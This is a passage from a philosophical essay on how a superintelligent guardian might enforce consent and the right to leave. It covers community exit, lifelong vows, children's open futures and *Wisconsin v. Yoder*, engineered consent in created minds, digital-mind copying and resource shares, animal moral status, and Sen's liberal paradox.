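The results were different when a large group left. A dispute over a church leader divided about a hundred Manitoba colonies into two nearly equal camps, and after years of lawsuits the leaders agreed to split the assets of the contested colonies in proportion to each side's numbers. A faction could leave with property when an individual couldn't, mainly because a faction is harder to evict and can keep a lawsuit going. American courts refused to rule in two cases from the same split because they would have had to settle a religious dispute. A guardian couldn't refuse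 to rule without affecting the outcome. It prevents people from seizing property by force, so if it didn't decide who owned a colony, it would in effect give the colony to whoever was living there.

The economist Ran Abramitzky has studied a similar problem in Israel's kibbutzim, which traditionally shared income and property. He found that better educated and more skilled members were more likely to leave, because they could earn more elsewhere. Common property helped to keep members from leaving, because those who left forfeited their share. The kibbutzim were far more open to the outside world than Ana's settlement, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would leave a closed community. But Abramitzky's findings suggest that the Hutterites are right to expect to lose members if they make exit payments.

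### What a guardian could supply

The philosopher Michael Otsuka has proposed a more egalitarian archipelago, which Baccarini and Perhat prefer to Kukathas's. Communities could still be theocratic and hierarchical, but they would have to educate people well enough to choose among communities and to live decently after leaving. Inequalities in people's opportunities for welfare would also be illegitimate. Otsuka admits that these duties could threaten the survival of some communities. Baccarini and Perhat therefore expect community leaders to refuse, and ask who would have the authority to make them comply. A guardian would have that authority, but it would have to decide how much help to provide and who should pay for it.

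| What the guardian supplies | How it helps Ana | What it costs the communities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | She no longer underestimates life elsewhere | Some control over what members hear |
| Transport | She can leave even if the elders own every vehicle | Taxes, and an outside official on their land |
| Assets | She recovers some or all of the 3 units she would forfeit | Forced sales of common property, or taxes on communities that never took anything from her |
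| A place that must admit her | She has somewhere to go | Land and public services, or the right to choose their own members |

Small grants would be the least disruptive way to give leavers assets. If the guardian gave every leaver enough to live on for two years, the Hutterites could keep their land and their doctrine. Other communities would pay for the grants, though, and so would bear the cost of a colony's rule that leavers forfeit their property. The guardian could instead charge the colony in instalments, up to the amount a person needs to start again. That would avoid a run on the colony's assets, but the colony would still have to set money aside for people who abandoned its faith.

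The right to leave is worth little if every other community may refuse to let Ana in. Alexander's capital city solves this by admitting everyone, but the guardian must then decide how good life in the capital should be. Suppose no other community wants Ana and life in the capital is worth 5 to her. Even with her property returned, leaving would give her 5 − 2 = 3, so she would stay. If life there were worth 7, she would go, and the elders would have to treat people better to keep them. A guardian could therefore put pressure on every community by improving its capital, or relieve that pressure by letting the capital become a refugee camp. Any standard it picks affects how badly a community can treat its members, so it can't avoid having some influence.

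Nothing in the table replaces lost ties. Kukathas (2012), in *Exit, freedom, and gender*, quotes a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini wrote in Java in 1899. She felt able to break with the old traditions but not with the parents she loved, and no grant or ticket would have helped her. A guardian could at least protect contact that both sides want. If the elders punished Ana's mother for writing to Ana, they would be interfering with two willing people. If her mother simply refused to write, the guardian would have no reason to act, and the loss to Ana might be just as great.

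### Closed borders and outside ideas

Telling people about alternatives conflicts with another part of Alexander's design, which lets each community, rather than each member, decide how much outside information to admit. If Ana's elders ban novels, UniGov would have to forbid her to buy one from a bookseller on the next island, even though she and the bookseller both agree to the sale.

Ana's staying can count as consent to the ban only if she knows about the alternatives, and a ban on outside information can keep her from learning about them. Justifying the ban by her staying is therefore circular unless she gets that knowledge from somewhere else. Alexander's compulsory lesson for children provides it once, but a woman of forty can't have learned from that lesson about a community founded last year.

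A guardian could let communities block uninvited messages from outsiders, while allowing any adult to ask in private for information about other places. This would protect a community from broadcasts without letting its leaders decide what each member may find out. The elders would object that a private line to the outside is no longer like a library, because AI systems are already so good at persuading people in conversation. The guardian could meet part of this objection by offering only a directory with each community's rules, its terms of entry and accounts by people who had moved in or out, though it would still have to decide which accounts to include.

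In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) examines the same conflict across a whole civilisation. He describes communities by how well they pass on their culture and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. He hopes for strong cultures with fairly open borders. If the borders close, strong cultures survive but trap their members. If cultures are weak and borders are open, a single culture may spread everywhere. Weak cultures behind closed borders could lose their identities and be unable to form new ones.

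In the same article, Aaron Aggarwal calls the central difficulty the "Symmetry Problem". When a community filters information to keep out an invading culture, it also suppresses dissent and traps people who might want to leave. Without the filters, the community is easier to overwhelm. Avoiding both problems requires a defence that blocks some influences and not others, and Aggarwal considers it an open empirical question whether one is possible. The article offers a way to classify possible futures but no measurements of how cultures spread, so it can't establish how open a border should be. It does give reasons to think that AI will make the trade-off worse. Personalised propaganda would make open borders more dangerous, and AI censors that read every incoming message would make closed borders more complete.

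Ramsahoye's historical examples also suggest a danger specific to guardians. A guardian that protected every community from outside pressure could keep a closed community closed for as long as the guardian lasted. In the past, outsiders have sometimes opened up closed societies, often by conquest and with terrible results of other kinds. Ramsahoye mentions that contact with the Islamic and Byzantine worlds helped end medieval Europe's stagnation, and that the British East India Company banned the burning of widows in India. He would permit targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that uses the principle of non-interference to trap its own people. He also wants groups that dislike every existing community to be able to found new ones.

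People who leave write letters and come back to visit, and their stories may be the most persuasive outside ideas. This is a problem for a simpler rule, under which a guardian would let people out unconditionally but let ideas in only with consent. The elders could keep the stories out only if they were allowed to cut off everyone who left, which would again make leaving harder.

### Competition for residents

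Alexander expects communities to treat people better when their workers can leave. The economist Charles Tiebout gave the classic version of this idea in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He imagined residents choosing among towns with different taxes and services. Families that want good schools move to towns that have them, and towns that waste money lose residents.

Tiebout assumed that residents know what every town offers and can move at no cost, that there are many towns to choose from, and that nobody's job ties them to a place. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect its neighbours. Ana's situation meets almost none of these conditions. A guardian that supplied information and transport would bring her closer to meeting them, but she would still have a family to consider, and Alexander doubts that many people would move for political reasons.

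Competition can protect Ana even if she never moves, as long as other people would. Suppose the burden of leaving is 2 for most of her neighbours and 5 for her, because she has ageing parents to care for. If the elders must offer everyone the same terms, they have to treat her well enough to keep her neighbours, but if they can set different terms for each person, they can treat her much worse. A rule against such discrimination would make competition more useful to the people with the strongest ties. However, the guardian would then be regulating how a community treats its members, which the plural-community designs are meant to avoid.

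In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that leaving can also weaken the pressure for reform. People can respond to a failing organisation by leaving or by complaining, and those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose 55 of a village's 100 adults want to let women own land, and 45 don't. The reformers can win a vote, but if 15 of them first move to a more liberal community, only 40 of the remaining 85 adults favour reform, and they lose. The 15 who left are better off, but the women who stayed have lost the majority that supported them. Elders who oppose reform might therefore pay for their critics to move away.

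Hirschman also thought that a credible threat to leave can make complaints more effective, so easier exit doesn't always harm those who remain. The effect depends largely on whether the elders need the people who might leave. They will probably make concessions to keep a doctor, but they may be glad to lose a troublesome poet. In the kibbutz evidence, the members with the best prospects elsewhere tend to leave, which gives communities a reason to compete for the skilled and neglect the rest. Competition for residents is therefore a useful supplement to other protections but a poor substitute for them, because it does least for people whom no community is trying to attract.

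### Giving up the right to leave

Suppose Ana wants to promise never to leave. She might be joining a religious order with lifelong vows, or a community that accepts only people who commit completely. She is competent, she knows the alternatives and nobody has threatened her. If she changes her mind twenty years later, the guardian must decide whether the community may hold her to her promise.

Locke thought that express consent to join a commonwealth, unlike tacit consent, binds a person for ever unless its government dissolves. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, says he believes that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes Otsuka as suggesting that if people have voluntarily agreed to live under oppressive laws, respect for their choices means accepting their society as legitimate. He uses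 this as a thought experiment about our deepest convictions and isn't defending any actual regime.

John Stuart Mill took the opposite view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up the freedom that is our reason for respecting his choices, so the contract should have no force. He also thought that outsiders should let the Mormons live under their own laws, including polygamy, provided that anyone dissatisfied could leave. Kukathas also forbids slavery, so even his archipelago limits what people may agree to.

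People sometimes have good reasons to restrict their own future choices. Kukathas mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Odysseus made a deliberate choice and then protected it from a temporary impulse, so the ropes served his autonomy. They also point out that he stopped the crew's ears without asking whether they wanted to hear the song. His case supports allowing a person to bind herself for a short time and a clear purpose. Someone giving up alcohol might reasonably ask a clinic to keep the doors locked for thirty days, but it doesn't follow that the clinic may confine them for decades.

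If the guardian enforced lifelong promises, many communities would probably start to require them. The elders could make every adult sign before she married or received a house, and then only people who had never joined anything would still have the right to leave. A waiting period would prevent hasty promises, but it wouldn't help someone who still meant her promise after a year and changed her mind after twenty. Letting her leave if she paid a penalty wouldn't solve the problem either. Ana gains only 1 by leaving with her property returned, so any penalty above 1 would be enough to keep her there.

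The guardian could let people make lifelong vows but refuse to enforce them. Someone who vowed to stay in a community could still keep her vow, and other members could think less of her if she broke it, but nobody could lock her in or fine her for leaving. This is probably the best rule for a guardian, because a mistake about a binding vow could last a lifetime and no one could defy the power that enforced it.

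A right to leave that can't be waived isn't a neutral rule. A person who believes that a vow matters only if she can't escape it couldn't make one that counted, however carefully she had thought it over. The superintelligence would be overriding a choice that met every condition for valid consent, because it puts her future freedom above the commitment she wants to make.

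## People who cannot consent: children, new minds and animals

An adult can refuse an operation, sign a charter or walk out of a community. A baby, a cow and a computer program that might be conscious can't do any of these things, so the guardian can't learn from them what other people may do to them. To apply the rule, it first needs to know which of them have boundaries. Ben can do whatever he likes to his cow if it has no boundary, but if it has one, almost everything he does to it, including letting the vet treat it, crosses that boundary without consent.

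Lakin and davidad's list of beings with boundaries begins with humans, but a reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. Critch's mathematics doesn't settle this, because a fetus has its own membranes but also lies inside its mother's skin, and one could draw the boundary at either.

If the guardian protects a fetus from conception, it will prevent every abortion on Earth, and women will have no way around it, though they have found ways around human laws. If it protects a child only from birth, it will stop anyone who uses force to prevent an abortion. The guardian could let each community decide, but only within limits, because a community free to decide who counts as a person could exclude disabled infants or the children of its enemies. The guardian's makers would have to set those limits from their own view of moral status, that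 is, of whose interests matter for their own sake.

Almost everyone would put a baby on the list, but a rule of non-interference alone does very little for one. Rothbard argued in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that parents may not attack their child but have no legal duty to feed it, because such a duty would force them to act. A guardian that followed him would stop a stranger from slapping the baby but let its parents starve it. One reply is that the parents owe the baby care because they put it in its helpless position, much as a driver owes help to someone he has knocked down. That gives the baby a claim against its parents, but an orphan needs a claim against people who did not cause its need.

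It is also unclear who may decide for the child. The baseline gives each person her own body, but her mother's body produced it. Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that if people own what they make, as Nozick's theory suggests, then mothers own their children and everyone starts life as someone's property. Nozick didn't want this conclusion, so he needs some other reason why people own themselves. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) instead ties parents' rights to the child's best interest, and concludes that custodial parents have far fewer rights over their children than people generally think. A guardian could enforce this view only if it knew what is in a child's interest, and the elders of Ana's settlement have their own view of what that is.

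### An open future

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to describe a child's interest without choosing a way of life for her. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, but only adults have others, such as the right to practise the religion they choose. Children have rights to food, shelter and care because they depend on adults, and also what Feinberg calls rights in trust. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes these as "autonomy rights in escrow", which others must preserve until the child is old enough to use them. For example, someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates her right to walk later, even though she can't walk yet.

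The right to leave a community looks like a right in trust. Suppose Ana's parents teach her no language that outsiders speak and tell her that everyone outside the community is a murderer. When she turns eighteen, the guardian will make sure nobody stops her from leaving, but she will be afraid to go and unable to talk to anyone outside. Her parents did everything that keeps her there before her consent counted, and nobody has interfered with her as an adult.

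Protecting a child's future is different from protecting her body. *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) asks whether the right Feinberg proposed under that name applies to circumcising boys without a medical reason. Circumcision permanently alters a boy's body but leaves him able to take up almost any occupation, whereas keeping a girl illiterate closes most occupations to her without touching her body. A guardian that prevented only physical interference would stop the circumcision and allow the girl to be kept illiterate. It would also have to stop vaccinations, unless parents may consent on a child's behalf. If they may consent to procedures that benefit the child, religious parents will argue that this covers circumcision, because membership of their faith is a greater benefit than immunity to measles.

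### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

American judges weighed these claims in a case about schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers took their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade, and a court fined each father $5. The Amish believed high school would expose teenagers to worldly values at the age when they should be learning farm and household work and preparing for baptism.

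In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the Amish fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that forcing the children to stay in school would burden the free exercise of religion and might endanger the community's survival. He thought one or two more years of school would add little, since the children had already learned to read, write and count and would learn a trade at home. He also saw no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society, and he expected employers to welcome their reliability and hard work.

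Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the majority had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and left out the children's. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds. Douglas accepted the result in her father's case but wanted the lower court to hear the other two children. The majority replied that the children weren't parties to the case, and that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and hadn't claimed that any child wanted to go to school.

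Burger gives great weight to a community's ability to continue and treats the children mostly as its future members, so his reasoning suits a design whose main units are communities. Douglas's reasoning is closer to a rule of consent, because he wants to know what each child thinks. But a girl of fifteen whose parents and teachers all share one faith will probably say that she shares it too, and if she doesn't, she must say so in public and then go home with her father. A guardian could ask her in private, but it still couldn't separate her own view from the effect of her upbringing, because there is no version of her without an upbringing to compare her with.

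The disputed period of schooling in *Yoder* was also short. Justice Byron White, who voted for the fathers, said the case would be very different if their religion forbade all schooling. A guardian would certainly meet communities that forbid it, and would need to decide how many years of school, and which subjects, a child can do without.

### Whether an open future is neutral

According to *Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg thought an impartial court would try to send a child into adulthood with as many open opportunities as possible. This aim can conflict with ways of life that depend on not being treated as one opportunity among many. Suppose a city school prepares a girl for 300 occupations and the settlement's school prepares her for three. The city school seems to leave her future more open, since she could still return to the settlement. But she couldn't return as someone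 who had never seriously imagined living elsewhere, which may be what the elders value. The philosopher Claudia Mills has questioned whether anyone can keep a child's future open in this general way. Years of violin practice make a career in music possible but leave less time for gymnastics, and learning about many religions doesn't give a child the experience of growing up in one.

Feinberg tried to avoid simply counting options by looking at the child's natural tendencies, so that a musical child should get music and an athletic child should get sport. A superintelligence might detect such tendencies early and accurately. The elders could accept its findings about Ana and still disagree about which tendencies to encourage, because the trait a city teacher calls curiosity might look like pride to them.

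Millum is more sceptical. In *No right to an open future*, he finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind, whether it forbids parents to close off options or requires them to provide some. He thinks the justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, undisputed rights. His view explains why mutilation and neglect are wrong without counting the options a child has left. But it gives a guardian less guidance, because people can disagree about what a child's interests are, as they did in *Yoder*.

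The guardian could require only that every child learn to read, learn a language spoken outside the community and learn how to leave, and that nobody permanently alter her body without a medical reason. This would leave the elders most of the school day and be much less intrusive than maximising her options. It still isn't neutral, because it treats the child as a separate person whose possible departure matters more than her parents' wish to raise her wholly inside their faith. It is probably the right choice under a rule that includes a right to leave, because parents could otherwise defeat that right by raising children who couldn't use it.

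### Two designs for children

UniGov offers a free ticket out to children as well as adults, and Alexander sets no minimum age. If an eight-year-old walks to the embassy because her parents sent her to bed early, UniGov must either fly her away from them or judge that she isn't yet competent to leave. But if it sends every eight-year-old home, it will return some to parents who beat them.

Scott Alexander recognises that giving children a way to leave isn't enough to protect them. In the version of his essay at Slate Star Codex Abridged, he writes that an abused child may not know that escape is possible, may think she is evil, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. So besides compulsory lessons about other communities, UniGov has "pretty strict laws on child-rearing", which he doesn't describe. He concedes that there is "no perfect, elegant solution". The lessons and laws imply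 that children have claims against their community that their parents can't waive, and they make UniGov a second guardian of every child in the archipelago.

Elders might fear that the lessons would empty their community within a few generations. Whether that happens depends on family size as well as on how many children leave. If each couple raises k children, a fraction f of them stay, and nobody joins from outside, each generation is kf/2 times as large as the one before. A community with six children per couple grows by half each generation even if half the children leave, while one with two children per couple shrinks if any leave. Archipelago would therefore favour communities with large families over time, although UniGov would never have chosen to do so.

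Leake avoids these disputes by ruling out having children. In a discussion of *everything is okay* with readers, she explains that her rules allow people to be copied but not to have children, who are "too hard for me to figure out". She adds that a more active Elua might find a way to make children workable. Copies seem easier because Ana can agree to be copied, and both Anas will remember agreeing, whereas a child can't agree to anything before she exists. The two Anas may later regret it for different reasons, since they would have only one house and one husband between them, but Ana could agree before the copying to let a coin toss decide who gets them.

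A reader objects that Elua would prevent many people in Leake's utopia from having the families they badly want. Leake replies that this is true only of those whom no alternative would satisfy. One alternative is that two people could create a merged version of their minds, which would state its wishes and then consent to being made childlike. Another is that the child's body could contain a "fake mind" with no moral status until a certain age, when the merged mind would replace it.

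Neither alternative removes the problem entirely. The merged mind is a new person who hasn't consented, even if its parents have. Building the fake mind requires a theory of moral status good enough to make certain that something that behaves like a four-year-old feels nothing. If the theory is wrong, the parents will have raised a real child and then replaced it. The couple may also object that they wanted to love somebody during those years. Leake's ban rests on the judgement that the chance of wronging a child outweighs the wishes of the people who want one. A rule of non-interference alone doesn't support that judgement, because conceiving a child crosses nobody's boundary.

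### Agreeing to be created

Roko's ELYSIUM allows entirely new minds if, in Cederborg's summary, they "enthusiastically consent" to their creation. Nobody can ask a mind before it exists, and any answer it gives afterwards comes too late to prevent its creation. The requirement can therefore only mean that the maker predicts the mind will approve. Doctors who presume that an unconscious patient would agree to treatment rely on values she already had, but the maker of a new mind can choose its values before predicting its answer.

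Approval from a mind built to approve of its life also gives the guardian no evidence that the life is good. Suppose the guardian thinks a certain life is equally likely to be good or bad for whoever lives it. An ordinary person approves of such a life 90% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. Her approval raises the probability that the life is good from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. A mind designed to approve would do so whether the life is good or bad, so its approval leaves the probability at 50%.

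Roko illustrates the difficulty with Reedspacer, an internet character who wants a volcano lair full of catgirls, women with feline features who exist to be his concubines. The catgirls are content, though Roko admits that a life with no other men and no other purpose isn't the best one for them. He calls this a kind of consensual harm and sees no "neat boundary" between acceptable and unacceptable cases. The neatest one he can find is informed consent, perhaps with a further test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. By that test, it would matter if Reedspacer beat the catgirls and made them sad all the time, but a moment of sadness may be acceptable.

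Roko also opposes a ban on creating catgirls, arguing that Reedspacer would sit alone in his volcano playing video games and the catgirls would be furious at losing an existence they would have enjoyed. But if nobody creates them, they won't exist to be furious. If possible people could complain of not existing, the guardian would be wronging an unlimited number of them every second, and a rule about consent would give it no useful guidance.

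The same fact makes it hard to explain how Reedspacer could wrong a catgirl by making her as he did. She can't say that she would otherwise have had a better life, because she would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In Gregory Kavka's 1982 example, a couple who had planned no child accept $50,000 to conceive one and hand it over as a slave. If the slave's life is still worth living, the contract hasn't made the child worse off. Measures of harm that compare a person's life with what would otherwise have happened give no clear answer here, because someone who never existed has no level of welfare.

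Nozick's side constraints work better for Kavka's slave. Once he exists, he has a boundary, and his owner violates it by holding him, regardless of what would have happened without the contract. A guardian would free him. It could offer the catgirls freedom too, but Reedspacer's advocate has designed them not to want it. Roko borrows Alexander's provision for children and suggests that a created mind should learn how the system works and be able to opt out. That would help a mind that merely lacked information, but a designer who knew about the lesson could build a mind that would still choose to stay.

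Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that AIs able to judge their own existence should be likely to approve of it. They don't think it is generally wrong to give a new mind particular motivations, but they say we should try not to create one that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its existence, "particularly to guard against engineered consent to misery". This rule assumes that misery is bad for a being whatever the being thinks of it, so adopting it sacrifices some of the neutrality that consent was supposed to provide. It also doesn't resolve the case of the cheerful servant, because she isn't miserable.

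One defense of designing her is that nobody chooses their own starting desires. Evolution gave human babies a strong attachment to whoever looks after them, and parents then spend years teaching them what to want. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, write that every culture uses education and admonishment to pass on respect for its norms, but that more people would object to instilling a specific disposition by editing genes. Even for simpler interventions, such as cloning a child or selecting her for certain traits, *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) found no consensus on whether they could wrong her by threatening her autonomy.

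The more important difference may be that ordinary parents can't rule out rebellion. A guardian could require every new mind to keep some ability to reconsider its purpose, and could check designs before anyone ran them. It would need to know how a catgirl would respond if Reedspacer became cruel or a better life became available. Testing this by running her in a simulation would mean being cruel to her, so the guardian would have to examine her design without running it, if that is possible. The requirement also assumes that a servant who might leave has a better kind of life than one who is happy and never would, which many people believe but the happy servant does not.

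### One founder and a billion copies

Copying a mind avoids the problem of designed values because the copy has the original's values. But it makes it harder to divide resources, because the population can grow very quickly. If a founder and all her copies each make one copy of themselves every year, there will be 2³⁰ of them after 30 years, or about 1.07 billion. Suppose the other 8 billion people don't reproduce. The table compares a rule that gives every new person an equal share of the world's resources with one that divides the founder's original allotment among her copies.

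| Years | Minds in the founder's line | Equal shares: what her line holds | Equal shares: what each other person keeps of her original share | Founder's allotment: what each copy gets of the founder's original share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00001% of everything | almost 100% | 1/1,024 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.01% | 99.99% | about a millionth |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 11.8% | 88.2% | about a billionth |
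| 33 | 8.59 billion | 51.8% | 48.2% | about 1/8.6 billion |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 99.3% | 0.7% | about a trillionth |

Under equal shares, if a woman copies herself and the number of copies doubles every year, everyone else will have almost nothing within 40 years. She hasn't entered anyone's home or taken anything by force, so the guardian has no reason under the bare rule to stop her. The doublings could also happen much faster than once a year, because software copies quickly wherever there is hardware to run it.

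In Shulman and Bostrom's account, a universal basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds would fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs, which may be far less. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be worse for humans. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

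Dividing the founder's allotment among her copies protects everyone else, because nobody outside her line loses anything. The rule shouldn't surprise the copies, since each remembers deciding to split what she had. But they can still outgrow the allotment. If it can support 1,000 minds, her line can double nine times and reach 512. The tenth doubling makes 1,024, and at least 24 of them can't live. The same rule is much harsher on children, because a tenth child would receive a tenth of what an only child would, though she had no part in the decision to have so many.

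Shulman and Bostrom ask what human societies would do if people could pour garden debris into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. They expect limits on reproduction, such as a bond large enough to cover each child's needs or permits issued under a quota. A bond would combine the two approaches in the table, because the founder would pay for her copies from her own allotment and could make another only if she could give it enough to live on. This is probably the fairest rule for copies, but it stops a person from using her own computer and her own mind as she likes. It also assumes that she has a duty to the copy before it exists, which non-interference can't explain.

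Somebody will break such a rule. If Ana secretly makes a million copies of herself without paying the bond, the guardian can't delete them, because they are people with boundaries. They will starve unless others pay for them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than other people, to reduce the incentive to make them. Each copy would then have fewer rights because of something Ana did, although each would remember doing it.

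Votes raise the same issue as money. In the table, the founder's line has an absolute majority after 33 years, and if all the copies still agree with her, her opinion becomes law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share her vote with her copies. Under that rule, within a few decades, a copy who had become a different person and disliked the founder would have a billionth of a vote.

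Copying also makes real consent easier to exploit. Out of 8 billion people, a few would willingly work sixteen hours a day for bare subsistence. An employer needs to find only one and license as many copies of her as he likes. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could become "an enormous exploited underclass". Nobody designed her to agree, and every copy would meet the usual conditions for valid consent. Anyone competing with the copies would see their wages fall towards the cost of running one.

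Two critiques question how these papers count people. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the papers don't distinguish a single mind whose claim is stronger than any human's from a large group whose ordinary claims add up. The distinction matters for a guardian under side constraints. A billion copies wouldn't entitle it to take Ana's kidney, because it doesn't add up claims against her body, but they would reduce her share of anything divided by head. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds the later list too anthropomorphic, as if it adapted a declaration of human rights to a world where the old categories no longer fit. If Ana runs a copy for an hour and then merges its memories with her own, the guardian must know whether somebody has died. Shulman and Bostrom note that a near-exact copy might be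 a new person or the same person running twice, and the guardian has to decide which before it can count people and give them equal shares.

### Animals and uncertain minds

Most legal systems treat a cow as property. A guardian that took its baseline from existing law would use force against a thief who stole Ben's cow but do nothing if Ben tortured it. Bostrom and Shulman think many animals, including dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows, are more likely than not to be conscious, and say society should help nonhuman animals too.

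Giving animals the same boundaries as people would change far more than farming. A dog can't agree to a leash, a vaccination or an owner. A zebra doesn't consent to being eaten by a lion, so the guardian would have to either protect it or explain why only humans can violate its boundaries. It wouldn't be enough to say that lions aren't responsible for what they do, because a toddler with a knife isn't responsible either, and the guardian would still be expected to intervene.

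Nozick considered a compromise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, we may use an animal for the sake of others if the total benefit is great enough, but we may not use a person that way. He doubted that this was an adequate view even of animals. The compromise would let a vet operate on the dog without its consent, and it would weigh a farmed pig's suffering against the pleasure of eating it. But the guardian would then have to add up welfare for pigs, which the rule was supposed to avoid. The compromise also assumes a line between two grades of moral status, and Nozick asked whether beings far above humans could then use us as we use animals.

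For programs, we may not even know whether there is anybody to protect. Bostrom and Shulman describe a virtual animal controlled by a learning algorithm, with damage sensors that give it negative rewards. It would learn to protect an injured limb, avoid what hurt it and look for virtual painkillers. It would therefore pass the behavioural tests scientists use for pain in real animals, but it might still lack some internal feature that matters. *Digital Minds* calls it reasonable to be highly uncertain whether the designs that produce consciousness will be commercially useful, but notes that some influential researchers are trying to build systems with features associated with it. If such systems prove profitable, their population could grow very fast because copies would cost little to make.

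Suppose Ben runs a million copies of a program that has a 1% chance of being conscious. The expected number of conscious minds is 10,000. But identical programs are presumably all conscious or all not, so there is a 99% chance that Ben is hurting nobody and a 1% chance that he is hurting a million. A guardian that protected only beings more likely than not to be conscious would leave him alone. One that acted on expected numbers would treat him like a man who had imprisoned 10,000 people. It would also have to take almost any program seriously if someone ran enough copies. Bostrom and Shulman note that several theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that even very simple systems are conscious to some degree.

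A graded rule could require precautions that take little effort for doubtful cases and full protection for likely ones. Ben might have to remove the virtual animal's damage signals where they served no purpose, but could still switch it off at night. This seems sensible, but the rule would then depend on a scale of how much each being matters instead of one boundary that others may not cross. The designers would have to choose that scale, and people who disagree about pigs would disagree about it too.

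### Suffering in a sealed domain

In an individual-world design, a mistake about moral status can stay hidden for as long as the guardian lasts. On Earth, a neighbour may hear a dog howling and call somebody. If Ben has his own world, he has no neighbours, and whatever he creates there depends on the guardian's checks for protection. Roko's cosmic block would let Ben stop other utopias from learning anything about him except the results of specified tests, such as whether torture is taking place. Such a test detects only the kinds of victims its designers thought of. If it checks only for pain in humanlike minds, Ben could fill a continent with suffering animals and still pass without lying or breaking any rule.

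The right to leave also fails to protect victims who are created inside a domain. They have never heard of anywhere else, they can't reach an embassy and many of them couldn't ask to leave. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people could create, imprison and kill digital minds inside a single private computer. They therefore want something like child protection services with the power to inspect privately owned computers. The inspector could be a digital mind with full access, which would report whether it had found a crime and then erase its memory of everything else. Everyone could examine its source code beforehand.

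Such an inspector would protect privacy much better than a human one, though it would still enter Ben's home without his permission. The guardian could make inspection a condition of giving him a domain at all. Ben couldn't negotiate over this condition, but it is easier to justify than most that a power no one can defy might impose, because the minds he creates can't negotiate over anything. Inspection also wouldn't correct a mistake in the list. If the list left out fish, the inspector wouldn't report a lake of dying fish as a problem.

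Bostrom and Shulman worry that an AI could create and mistreat someone just by thinking, because a sufficiently detailed mental model of a person might be conscious. They would allow a digital actor to play a character in pain, as human actors do, unless the performance produced an inner model that really suffered.

The guardian itself would often have reason to do this. It might simulate a panel to settle an unclear case, as Neyman suggests, or model how a patient would answer if she understood her operation. If the models were detailed enough to be people, the guardian would create thousands of them without their consent, put some through frightening experiences, and delete them once it had its answer. Its makers would have to limit the models' detail, which would make the guardian worse at predicting what real people would agree to.

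## Wishes about how other people live

Even if a guardian protected every boundary perfectly, some people would be unhappy about how others lived within theirs. Ana's elders may hate that people dance in a community a thousand miles away, and Ana may be miserable because her brother drinks alone in a world of his own. Nobody has interfered with Ana or her elders, so their wishes have no weight under the bare rule. Roko expects such wishes to cause more trouble in ELYSIUM than aggression would, because people would haggle over what rights they have in one another's utopias.

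A guardian can ignore people's wishes about how others live when it decides whom to stop. It has to consider those wishes if it is also supposed to bring about whatever everyone prefers, because that aim can conflict with even a tiny amount of personal freedom.

### One book and two readers

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that this conflict is unavoidable. He showed that no method of ranking social states, which are complete descriptions of a society and everyone's position in it, can meet three conditions. The method must work whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers one state to another, it must rank the preferred state higher, which economists call the Pareto principle. And at least two people must each have at least one pair of states whose ranking they alone decide, because the choice between those states is a private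 matter.

His example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Prude may read, Lewd may read, or nobody may read. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it because, as a passage in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) puts it, his "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption". His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

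| Comparison | Who settles it | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads, or nobody does | Prude, since it is his own reading | Nobody reads |
| Lewd reads, or nobody does | Lewd, since it is his own reading | Lewd reads |
| Prude reads, or Lewd does | Both, since they agree | Prude reads |

Prude reading therefore ranks above Lewd reading, which ranks above nobody reading, which ranks above Prude reading. Whichever state society chooses, another ranks higher.

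The same thing can happen with any two private matters. Suppose Ana may decide between states x and y, and Ben between z and w. From best to worst, Ana ranks the states w, x, y, z, and Ben ranks them y, z, w, x. Ana's right puts x above y, and both prefer y to z. Ben's right puts z above w, and both prefer w to x, so the combined ranking is circular.

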